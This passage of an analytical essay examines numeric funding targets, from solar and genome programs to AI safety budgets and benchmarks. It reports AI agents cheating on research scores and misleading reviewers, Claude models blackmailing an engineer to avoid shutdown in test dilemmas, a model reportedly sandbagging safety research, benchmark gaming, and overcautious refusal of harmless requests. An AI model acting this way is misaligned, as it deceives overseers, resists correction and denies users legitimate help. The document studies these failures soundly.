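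Bullard blames planning and permission costs for the result on homes. These costs had fallen by more than half, but other costs fell faster, so planning and permission ended up as more than half of the total. The average building department took a month to approve a project. The target could focus only people who had a reason to care about it. Panel makers had one because they would lose customers if they ignored falling prices, but a town's building department lost nothing by ignoring the Department of Energy.

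In 2021, Bullard also wrote that the quality of solar systems had improved as costs fell. Operators started finding the unexplained cracks in their panels at about the same time.

### What the successes had in common

A numeric target is more likely to work when the metric is close to the goal. The Army's weight limit was a poor guide to how soon a brigade could fight, while a lower sequencing cost directly let scientists read more DNA. But closeness isn't enough. A higher mpg also saves fuel directly, yet the car partnership could not build an affordable car.

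Outside measurement was important in speech recognition, where NIST did the scoring. It is less clearly necessary for success in general, because the genome institute and the Department of Energy largely relied on figures from their own centers and laboratories. Their safeguard was that customers could find out what a sequencing machine or a solar plant really cost. The car partnership's confidential cost projections had no such check. Measurement also has to have consequences. The Pentagon's testers repeatedly found that weapons were unreliable, but the weapons still went into full production.

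Competition between approaches separates the cases somewhat better. SunShot and the genome institute supported several technologies at once, while all three concept cars were diesel hybrids and the Army ended up with one vehicle design built around one weight limit. Speech recognition fits this pattern less neatly. Many teams competed, but for years most used versions of the same statistical model, and some alternatives survived because of separate funding for novel approaches.

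Of the possible conditions for success, fast feedback fits these cases best. A speech team could score a new idea as soon as its system had processed the recordings, and a sequencing laboratory could calculate its costs after each run. The Army, by contrast, could not learn whether its network would make up for thin armor until it had built the network. Solar power had both fast and slow feedback, since falling prices were visible immediately but weak glass took years to crack.

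Other funders can cover what a target leaves out, but only if someone makes sure they do. The genome institute itself paid for research on interpreting DNA, and DARPA paid for its novel approaches. The Army had no such arrangement for the radios it needed from other offices. Nobody had taken responsibility for how thin glass would age on very large panels.

Coming close to the successful targets was also valuable, unlike coming close to the Army's weight limit. EARS missed its target, but each reduction in errors made transcripts more useful, and a $4,000 genome was still far cheaper than a $19 million one.

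These comparisons rest on five programs that are well known partly because they turned out so well or so badly. Three succeeded and two failed, so a condition assigned by coin flips would have a 1 in 32 chance of being present in every success and absent from every failure. Someone who considered 20 irrelevant conditions would have a 47 percent chance of finding at least one that fit perfectly. People also write histories of speech recognition and the $1,000 genome because both succeeded, and few write about a program that set a numeric target, missed it and closed.

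A fairer sample would include every research program that adopted a numeric target in a given year, with each program tracked to its deadline. SunShot's three targets for solar panel systems are a tiny sample of this kind, and the program met one of them.

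## Which numbers guide AI safety funding today?

SunShot and the $1,000 genome program both started from a cost people could already measure. AI safety research tries to ensure that AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, do what people intend and don't cause serious harm. It has no agreed measure of success, because nobody can count disasters that haven't happened, and a system that behaves well in tests may behave differently once people rely on it. Osborne and Barez (2026) say in *Flying blind into the AI age* that better measurement is urgently needed.

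AI safety research can have numerical targets for its inputs, outputs or outcomes. An input target sets the amount of a resource that goes into the research, such as money or computing power. An output target sets a score on a test, such as the share of harmful requests a model refuses. An outcome target would set the level of risk itself, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year that a particular system causes a disaster.

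### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, Superalignment, to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The announcement, quoted in Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024), also said that OpenAI wanted to solve the problem "within four years". OpenAI specified how much computing power the team would get but set only a deadline for the result, so people could have disagreed about whether the team had succeeded even if it had lasted until July 2027.

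Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team never received anything close to the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it less than a year after it began.

One of Kahn's sources said nobody had made clear how to calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent every year, 5 percent every year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. The table assumes that OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023 and shows the total computing the team should have received under each reading, in chip-years (one chip running for one year).

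| Reading of the pledge | After one year | After three years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% every year | 5,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% for three years, then 17% | 1,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 |

The team received 1 to 2 percent of OpenAI's compute, according to a summary of a New Yorker investigation in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*. If that is a share of the same pool, it was far below what the first reading required and well below what the second did, but on schedule under the third. OpenAI could have given the team very little until the summer of 2026 and still claimed to be keeping its promise.

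The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's capacity had doubled every year, 5 percent of the original pool would have been about 0.6 percent of its capacity in the fourth year. OpenAI later described the pledge as covering AI safety in general, which is easier to meet because it can include work the company would have done anyway. Chinese manufacturers could similarly relabel office costs as research.

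Goodhart's law explains little of this failure, since nobody raised the number at the expense of the goal. OpenAI's leaders controlled the number and didn't deliver it. An advantage of input targets is that a company can meet one by deciding to, whereas no official could decide that solar power would cost $1 per watt. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter, so it could have published a definition of the 20 percent and a quarterly figure. Instead, outsiders had to rely on anonymous sources.

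### A third of the budget

In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called for spending at least one third of AI research budgets on safety and ethics, a much larger input target. A share of the current budget has an advantage over OpenAI's fixed pool because it grows with spending on more capable systems.

A target of spending one-third of AI research budgets on safety requires a definition of safety research, and much of the work is hard to classify. Training a model to follow instructions makes it safer in some ways and also makes it easier to sell. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on AI research, including $1 billion on work that everyone would call safety and $2.5 billion on work of this mixed kind. Its safety share is 10 percent if the mixed work is excluded and 35 percent if it is included, so the company could meet the target by reclassifying work without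 changing its research.

Spending is also a poor measure of results. A spending target makes most sense when a field has so little money that almost any increase would help, which is becoming less true of AI safety. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

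Coefficient Giving calls these figures "a proxy" for how many good opportunities it is finding, and says it puts impact ahead of moving money. It hasn't promised to reach a particular total, so the figures are a metric, not a target. They could become a target if donors judged the funder by its growth, because staff would then have a reason to approve weaker proposals. The funder says it expects to keep rejecting many proposals, including good ones.

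### Test scores and levels of risk

Output targets are common in machine learning but seem to play little part in safety funding. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, scored automated systems on finding and fixing software flaws and paid the winning team $4 million. However, it tested whether AI could secure other software, not whether AI itself was safe, and teams competed for the best score instead of aiming for a fixed one.

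The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a Challenge Fund that invites researchers to answer a written challenge statement. It offers £50,000 to £200,000 for proposals with a clear route to practical impact. Like SunShot's officials, the institute asks whether the research would happen without its money.

A funder can pay for a test without setting a target score. In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* offered roughly $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. One area was benchmarks for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Each benchmark would be a set of tasks that a good method should solve, so researchers could compare methods. Such a benchmark is closer to DARPA's common speech test than to its EARS target.

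Outcome targets are rarer still. The closest example may be Safeguarded AI, a program that the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started in 2024. It set out to develop quantitative safety guarantees for AI, like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft. But each guarantee would apply to one system in one setting, so it wouldn't give the whole field a numerical target.

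Some simple arithmetic shows why a level of risk is hard to verify. Suppose a funder wants evidence that a system fails disastrously less than once in a million uses. If the true rate were exactly one in a million, the chance of seeing no failures in n uses would be about

e^(−n/1,000,000),

which falls to 5 percent at about 3 million uses. So 3 million uses without a disaster would be fairly strong evidence that the rate is below one in a million.

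Estimating a model's failure rate from test trials assumes that the uses in the test resemble the later ones. Open Philanthropy was concerned about models that misbehave badly only in situations that are rare before release and common afterward. Even three million trials without a failure would give little assurance about such a model. The funder therefore asked for methods that use a model's internal structure to estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by sampling. If those methods worked, they would provide part of the measurement an outcome target needs. For now, funders are still paying for research on how to measure the risk.

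### How funders judge research without a score

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which ARIA, OpenAI and Anthropic also support, states its aims as two questions: how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them (UK AI Security Institute, *Our priority research areas*). In its first round, the project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects (UK AI Security Institute, *The Alignment Project*), an average of about £450,000 each.

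Assessors for the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project asked whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. The innovation criterion in *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* called for research that would "go beyond incremental improvements to existing work", and the feasibility criterion called for clearly defined objectives and expected outcomes. The institute pays monthly in arrears, subject to reports on milestones, and its staff check at the end whether the team has achieved everything it agreed to.

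Any numbers therefore appear only in individual contracts, and a team that misses a milestone loses its payment without the mission being redefined. The two criteria still conflict, because a researcher with a very new idea often can't predict the outcome. Müller had the same complaint about grant panels in general. The institute reduces the problem somewhat by giving each shortlisted applicant an expert who helps develop the proposal for four weeks, while a separate panel makes the final assessment.

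Coefficient Giving relies even more on judgment. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) describes two and a half years on its AI governance team. Grantmakers there consider whether a plan makes sense and whether the team proposing it can carry it out. They sometimes make the second half of a grant depend on milestones.

Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to a new research organization called Resolution. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the base is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. So about a third of the money depends on inputs, and the announcement mentions no test score.

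A score would suit this grant badly because Resolution aims either to make progress toward alignment that people can be more confident in or to find out why alignment is hard. A convincing negative result about alignment could be among the most useful things it produces, whereas SunShot would have failed if its researchers had shown that solar power must remain expensive. Resolution also prefers theory, partly because theory offers more ways to check an answer than what it calls "empirical metric climbing".

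Other funders also describe what they want in words. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* invites founders to create the research, technologies and institutions that AI safety lacks. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for work on a deliberately incomplete list of research directions. EA Funds, which is starting a fund for transformative AI, expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and an occasional great success to make up for the rest. A target for the average grant would therefore mostly discourage the risky grants that the fund exists to make.

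None of these funders' documents sets a numeric mission for safety, but a funder can favor familiar work even without a numeric target or deadline. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its 21 areas were "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It also set a high bar for new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligent systems.

Judgment is also hard for outsiders to check. Hazell writes that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe. One public example is MATS, a training program that began in 2019 with a $250,000 grant and five fellows. It now runs several groups of about 100 people a year and reports that over 80 percent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is a good result for a small grant, but it was picked out afterward, and Thakur objected when health agencies presented Congress with successes chosen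 that way. The result also measures how many people work on safety, which is a proxy for how safe AI systems are.

### More money and few people to judge it

Hazell estimated in March 2026 that only 30 to 60 people in the world investigate and recommend AI safety grants full-time, though he spent 20 minutes on the estimate. If AI safety grants totaled $1 billion a year, each person would be responsible for $17 million to $33 million. He regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay promising proposals because it had too few staff to evaluate them.

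Coefficient Giving has simplified its grant decisions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. The funder took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute meant to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Speed is valuable if dangerous AI systems may arrive within a few years. But when so few people are spending so much, a quick score for ranking proposals becomes more tempting.

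Funding could grow a great deal or collapse. Stan (2026) estimated in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave would be $40 billion a year and wrote that it depended on two stock market listings. If a tenth of that went to AI safety, it would be four times what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field this year. Chen (2026) noted on November 26 in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that Anthropic had since gone public.

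Chen first asked how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter reported an estimate of 10 percent from the AI model Claude but would have guessed higher. Chen suspected that major donors had much of their wealth tied to AI, so a crash could also shrink safety budgets. Another comment suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding would matter less after a crash. That is true only if a crash slows the development of dangerous systems about as much as it slows the research meant to control them.

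### Where the comparison with solar fails

An output target most resembles SunShot's goal. For example, a funder could set a goal that models refuse 99 percent of the harmful requests on a standard test by 2028. This target would have a metric, a value and a date, and many teams could compete to reach it. But a refusal rate measures the outcome safety researchers want much less directly than dollars per watt measured the affordability of solar power.

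Solar cost is also measured per watt, a physical unit that is the same in every laboratory, so SunShot could compare savings on permits with savings on cells. Safety has no unit that would let a funder compare halving a model's rate of deceptive answers with building a better system to monitor it. Even two refusal rates are comparable only if they come from the same requests and the same scoring rules.

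Solar power also has a market price, which would have exposed a badly wrong cost estimate, but nobody buys safety separately from the rest of an AI model. Customers can tell whether a model is useful, but they can't tell a one-in-a-million chance of disaster from a one-in-a-billion chance, and many of the people a disaster would harm might never have used the model.

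## Do the same distortions appear in AI safety research?

A safety metric can distort either a model or a whole research field. Training can raise a model's score on a safety test without improving its behavior elsewhere. Funding can lead researchers to choose projects that will raise a score instead of projects that would do more to make AI safe.

Most of the evidence is about models, because a laboratory can train the same model in two ways and compare the results within days. Nobody can rerun a research field with different funding, and the main safety funders have not set numeric missions that anyone could study.

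Two experiments published by the AI company Anthropic in 2026 fall somewhere in between. In both, AI agents did the work of researchers, proposing methods and running experiments to try to raise a score. The agents have no careers to protect, but they did have a numerical target, and they left a record of everything they tried.

### Nine agents and one score

People may eventually have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Researchers study a stand-in for this problem, in which a weak model labels the training examples for a stronger one. Some of the labels are wrong, so researchers test how much of the strong model's ability the training can still bring out.

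The usual metric is the "performance gap recovered":

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model picks the better of two chatbot answers 60 percent of the time, and the strong model would do so 80 percent of the time if it trained on correct labels. If the strong model reaches 65 percent after training on the weak model's labels, it has recovered 5 points of the 20-point gap, for a score of 0.25.

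*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) gave this problem to nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. In the example above, these scores would correspond to 64.6 and 79.4 percent.

The 0.97 somewhat overstates how well the agents did, since they could submit answers to the same test as often as they liked. Results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method scored 0.94 on math problems and 0.47 on coding problems, which was still twice the human result. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made the model worse at coding.

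Wen and colleagues also tried one method, which had scored 0.78 in the experiment, on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4. It improved the model by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect that they applied the method too crudely, and a single attempt can't show whether it works on production models. However, they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were developed on.

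Each of the nine agents had started from a different, deliberately vague direction, such as using interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. Without assigned directions, agents soon converged on a few ideas, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers.

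The target probably wasn't the main cause of this crowding, though it resembles the drift toward familiar work that critics of targets expect. Both groups of agents had the same target. Wen and colleagues also had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments, and those ideas leaned heavily toward self-training too. The crowding seems to come mostly from using many copies of one model, which tend to produce similar ideas. It also lowered the score, so a manager who cared only about the score would have wanted to prevent it.

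### Ten failures and some favorite techniques

The second experiment, in August, was much broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten kinds of misbehavior in small, publicly available models. Five agents worked on each kind for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about half an hour of training on one chip.

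The agents' score combined three to five safety benchmarks, each a standard set of tests for one kind of unsafe behavior. On each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much a method closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. For example, a method that raised a model's score from 40 to 70 percent closed half the gap.

They then took the geometric mean, which penalizes uneven results. With two benchmarks, closing 80 percent of the gap on one and 20 percent on the other gives √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40 percent, rather than the ordinary average of 50 percent. A method that made no progress on one of its benchmarks scored zero overall.

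| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
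| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information when it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The failures used different models and tests, so the percentages don't show which failure is easiest to fix.

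The agents mostly refined methods already in the research literature. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals used one published technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95 percent trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. On two of the failures, though, the agents switched to a different kind of training partway through because it scored better.

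It isn't clear that this incremental approach hurt the agents' results much. Chen and colleagues ran two extra agents that could use a method only if another AI model judged it sufficiently novel. These agents' best scores matched or beat those of the ordinary agents. In a separate audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy. In another test, 30 runs that started from human researchers' ideas did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

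Those ideas came from 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that the humans covered. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of their lead is luck, as with a solar laboratory that makes 100 cells and reports the best one.

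### Did the models really improve?

Chen and colleagues checked whether the agents had only taught the models to pass particular tests. For each failure, they used a benchmark that the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten. The gains also held when the researchers applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

The researchers also used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, plays them out with the model being tested and looks for bad behavior. The agents' methods improved the results on almost every failure, which is good evidence that the models' behavior had changed beyond the benchmarks.

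However, the improvement depended on using several benchmarks. When Chen and colleagues had agents work on prompt injection with only one benchmark, the best method closed 71 percent of the gap on it. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other, widening the gap by 12 percent.

They repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each working toward a different benchmark. Every team improved on its own benchmark, but its winning method barely changed the average score on the other tests. An agent or company that reported only the benchmark it had trained for would have seemed to be making excellent progress.

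Even with several benchmarks, the highest-scoring methods were not much safer. For two failures, the researchers ranked all methods by score and audited four from different parts of the ranking. Audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer.

| Model | Deception audit | Prompt injection audit |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method at the 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
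| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

On prompt injection, the method near the middle improved results by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. On deception, it did about as well as the winner. These results resemble the noise model, in which a score separates good projects from bad ones but is a poor guide to the order of the finalists.

Four methods on two failures are too few to be sure that the gains flatten. Either random error in the scores or overfitting to the benchmarks could also produce this pattern, so the cause can't be identified from the pattern alone. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn against diagnosing one of Manheim and Garrabrant's four kinds of failure from symptoms alone.

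### Training on cases like the test

The clearest example of a neglected quality comes from Anthropic's attempt to fix its own models. Some Claude models had behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried the obvious remedy of training a model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well.

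Training the AI on example answers to cases like the test lowered its rate of bad behavior on the test from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the AI's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 percent. But training on cases like the test did not reduce bad behavior in separate automated audits.

Kutasov and colleagues got better results from training examples that looked much less like the test. In these examples, a user, not the AI, faces an ethical dilemma, and the AI gives advice. Training on them produced the same improvement on the test with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader audit.

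A funder that looked only at the original test would have considered the two kinds of training equally successful. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that training on cases like the test makes remaining problems harder to detect. After such training, a low blackmail rate is no longer good evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

The problem appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic trained it on artificial dilemmas of this kind, and its blackmail rate fell nearly to zero. But in situations very different from the training examples, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

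### Helpfulness and other side effects

Safety training can also damage qualities that a safety score doesn't measure. A model that refuses every request will never help with a harmful one, but it is useless. In the single-benchmark jailbreak experiment, some methods left the model answering only 6 percent of harmless requests. Chen and colleagues required at least 58 percent, so they rejected those methods. On one benchmark, the rejected methods had closed 80 percent of the safety gap, compared with 29 percent for the accepted ones.

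The same conflict appeared when agents worked on ten failures at once in a larger model. The highest-scoring version had a combined safety score of 48, while the best version that passed every check scored below 22. The higher-scoring version differed mainly in refusing more harmless requests. Of the 73 versions that failed a check, 69 refused too much.

A check works only if it is strict enough to detect the damage. In the main August experiment, the researchers rejected any method that clearly harmed a model's knowledge, math or ability to follow instructions. The ten winning methods all passed, yet the instruction-following score fell in all ten models, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check used only 200 test prompts, so it could miss a drop of up to about 11 to 13 points.

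Each drop was small enough to be noise on its own. But if scores were equally likely to rise or fall by chance, all ten would fall only once in 1,024 experiments. This slightly overstates the evidence, because the models answered the same prompts and some shared a baseline. Still, the safety gains probably came with a real drop in scores, and reporting only that all ten methods had passed would have hidden it.

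### A proxy that guided a field

Research on sparse autoencoders is a better example of a metric influencing a whole group of researchers. A sparse autoencoder is an interpretability tool that translates an AI model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at any time. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to something a person can understand, such as a language or a profession.

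Nobody has a list of the true features to check against, so researchers have relied on two proxies: how few features are active, and how accurately those features can reconstruct the original activity. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) says that the trade-off between these proxies guided most attempts to improve the tool.

An autoencoder with unlimited features could score perfectly on these proxies without explaining anything about the model. It could assign a separate feature to every possible state of the model. Only one feature would be active at a time, and the reconstruction would be perfect, but the features would merely list the states.

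Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven types and compared them on eight metrics, several of which were closer to practical uses. Autoencoders that scored better on the usual proxies did not reliably do better on the other metrics. A type called Matryoshka, which learns both broad and narrow features, did slightly worse on the usual trade-off but best on five of the eight metrics. A researcher who looked only at the trade-off might have abandoned that type. On several of the practical tasks, simpler methods beat all the autoencoders.

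A year later, Chanin, who had also worked on SAEBench, examined most of the new metrics in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them. At some settings, both gave an autoencoder a worse score the longer it trained. Matryoshka had done best on five metrics, including these two, so its advantage is less certain than it first seemed.

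Chanin also compared four very similar autoencoders, since researchers usually make progress through small changes. He trained each one three times from different random starting points. Only seven of the 34 scores he calculated showed differences between the designs that were larger than chance would explain, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On nine of the scores, a different design came first in each round of training. A team that ran this test only once could easily publish an improvement that was just luck, and other teams might build on it.

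This is evidence that a proxy can misdirect a field, but researchers adopted the proxy themselves because it was easy to calculate, and funders did not set it as a target. Open Philanthropy supported the work on SAEBench, so in this case a funder helped expose a weak metric.

### Agents that cheated

Agents in both Anthropic experiments sometimes tried to raise their scores without doing better research. In April, they exploited shortcuts in the data and weaknesses in the scoring system. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught.

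The August experiment had stricter rules. The agents could not see the test questions, and an automated monitor had to approve their code before they could run it. When another monitor reviewed 1,601 transcripts, it found cheating attempts in 39, or 2.4 percent. In about two-thirds of these, the agent tested the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance. Others tried to get around the rules on training data or to mislead the reviewer. None of these attempts became a reported result.

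The 39 transcripts include only the cheating that the monitor recognized. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because the agents' intentions still tend to appear in their written reasoning, though later models might reveal their intentions there less often. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

### Safety scores that rise by themselves

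Reported progress can mislead even when nobody cheats. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measured how capable a model was. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary capability improvements as safety progress.

To test whether more capable models also score as safer, researchers combined the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and math into a single capability score. They then measured how closely this score correlated with the models' safety scores. A correlation of 100 percent would mean that capability and safety put the models in exactly the same order, and −100 percent would mean the opposite order.

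| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving well in text adventure games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Disagreeing with a user who is wrong | −67% |

The capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5 percent on average, so the top three benchmarks looked much like additional capability tests. On the bottom two, more capable models tended to behave worse. Ren and colleagues suggested that tests of what a model knows about ethics may track capability more closely than tests of what it tends to do, but warned against relying on this distinction without measuring.

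A safety gain can be real even when the correlation is high. A more capable model may repeat fewer misconceptions, just as solar power did reach 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. But it is hard to decide who deserves the credit. If TruthfulQA scores rise whenever companies build larger models, a program whose target is a higher score may reach it even if its researchers contribute nothing.

Later studies suggest that the link between safety and capability depends heavily on the benchmark and the scoring. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models choose unsafe actions and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability. That fits the distinction between knowledge and behavior, but the study used a different measure of capability, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

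*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) tested up to 22 models on four safety benchmarks for AI agents. In one of these, R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and decides whether they were unsafe. The usual R-Judge score correlated strongly with general knowledge, at 0.76, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless correlated at only 0.16. So the same answers can appear to measure capability or not, depending on how researchers score them.

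The usual R-Judge score also has a more basic flaw. It combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" therefore catches all of them and is right 52.7 percent of the time, which gives it a score of

2 × 1 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69.

Five of the 21 real models scored lower than this, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

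Comparisons of only a few models can also mislead. Across seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks. This looked like a trade-off, but the correlation disappeared when they looked at 18 models. A funder that had acted on the first result might have paid for research on a trade-off that did not exist.

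### What a pass rate leaves out

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. They found that 81 percent tested only for known risks, and only two looked for completely unforeseen ones. About 79 percent relied mainly on pass or fail rates, which count a rude remark and help with a weapon as equal failures. Only 36 distinguished between more and less serious harm.

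A pass rate is also a poor guide to how often harm will happen in practice. In one of the review's examples, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 84.8 percent of those for sexual content. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 0.05 percent of requests concerned self-harm and 5.93 percent sexual content. Multiplying each failure rate by the frequency of such requests gives about 11 self-harm failures and 9,000 sexual-content failures per million requests.

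The two problems look fairly similar by refusal rate, but their estimated numbers of failures differ by a factor of about 800. The 11 failures involving self-harm could still matter more, because one of them might lead to a death. A company could raise its overall refusal rate by working on whichever category was easiest, and the rate would not show whether it had prevented much harm.

Yu and colleagues argue that fixed metrics invite gaming, citing Goodhart's and Campbell's laws. Their review documents what the benchmarks omit, but it does not test whether anyone exploited the omissions. Kutasov and colleagues' results are much better evidence of the danger of such gaming.

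In September 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI risk, described the same problem in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She wrote that AI companies report good results on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether their training "simply taught the models to game these benchmarks". She added that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control.

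Her concern is plausible because the problem has already occurred on a small scale, with the blackmail test. It doesn't always occur, since the models in the August experiment improved on tests that the agents had not seen. An outsider who sees only a company's final score can't tell which case the score reflects. Anthropic could tell because it knew what it had trained on and had separate audits for comparison.

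Even a good audit can become a target. In another part of the August work, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. But the agents had been trying to improve the score on that audit, so it was no longer an independent check. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the model more likely to notice it was being tested, which removes one way of gaming the result.

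### Will research follow what agents can score?

If agents become much better at raising scores, they could also change which safety problems people work on. In August, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. But the agents need a score to raise. Anthropic chose the April problem because it had a single objective measure of success, and acknowledged that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

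A funder that compared projects by visible progress per dollar would therefore have a new reason to favor problems with benchmarks. Problems without them, such as recognizing a kind of failure no one has seen yet, would look slow and expensive. This could distort the field even if every reported gain were real.

Wen and colleagues, by contrast, argue that handing well-defined problems to agents would give human researchers more time for vaguer and riskier ideas. This division of labor resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another. It would work only if employers and funders kept paying people for work that had no score.

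The experiments can't show which of these will happen, because they measured models and methods instead of budgets. Better evidence would come from tracking what share of money and staff time goes to problems without benchmarks as agents take over more of the benchmarked ones. If that share fell sharply while the problems without benchmarks remained unsolved, it would suggest that the field was following its metrics.

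## How can a funder use numbers with less distortion?

Some AI safety researchers want many more problems that have a score. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, by the pseudonymous writer frmsaul (2026), proposes a large benchmark for AI systems that do safety research. It would consist of "number-go-up" tasks, whose results anyone can check from a number, such as a measure of how well a model resists jailbreaks. People could give these tasks even to AI agents they didn't fully trust, because poor work would usually get a poor score.

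frmsaul also hopes a benchmark would expose models that deliberately do worse safety research than they could, and writes that OpenAI recently caught its GPT-6 Astra model doing this. A public ranking might also push AI companies to compete over whose model does the best safety research.

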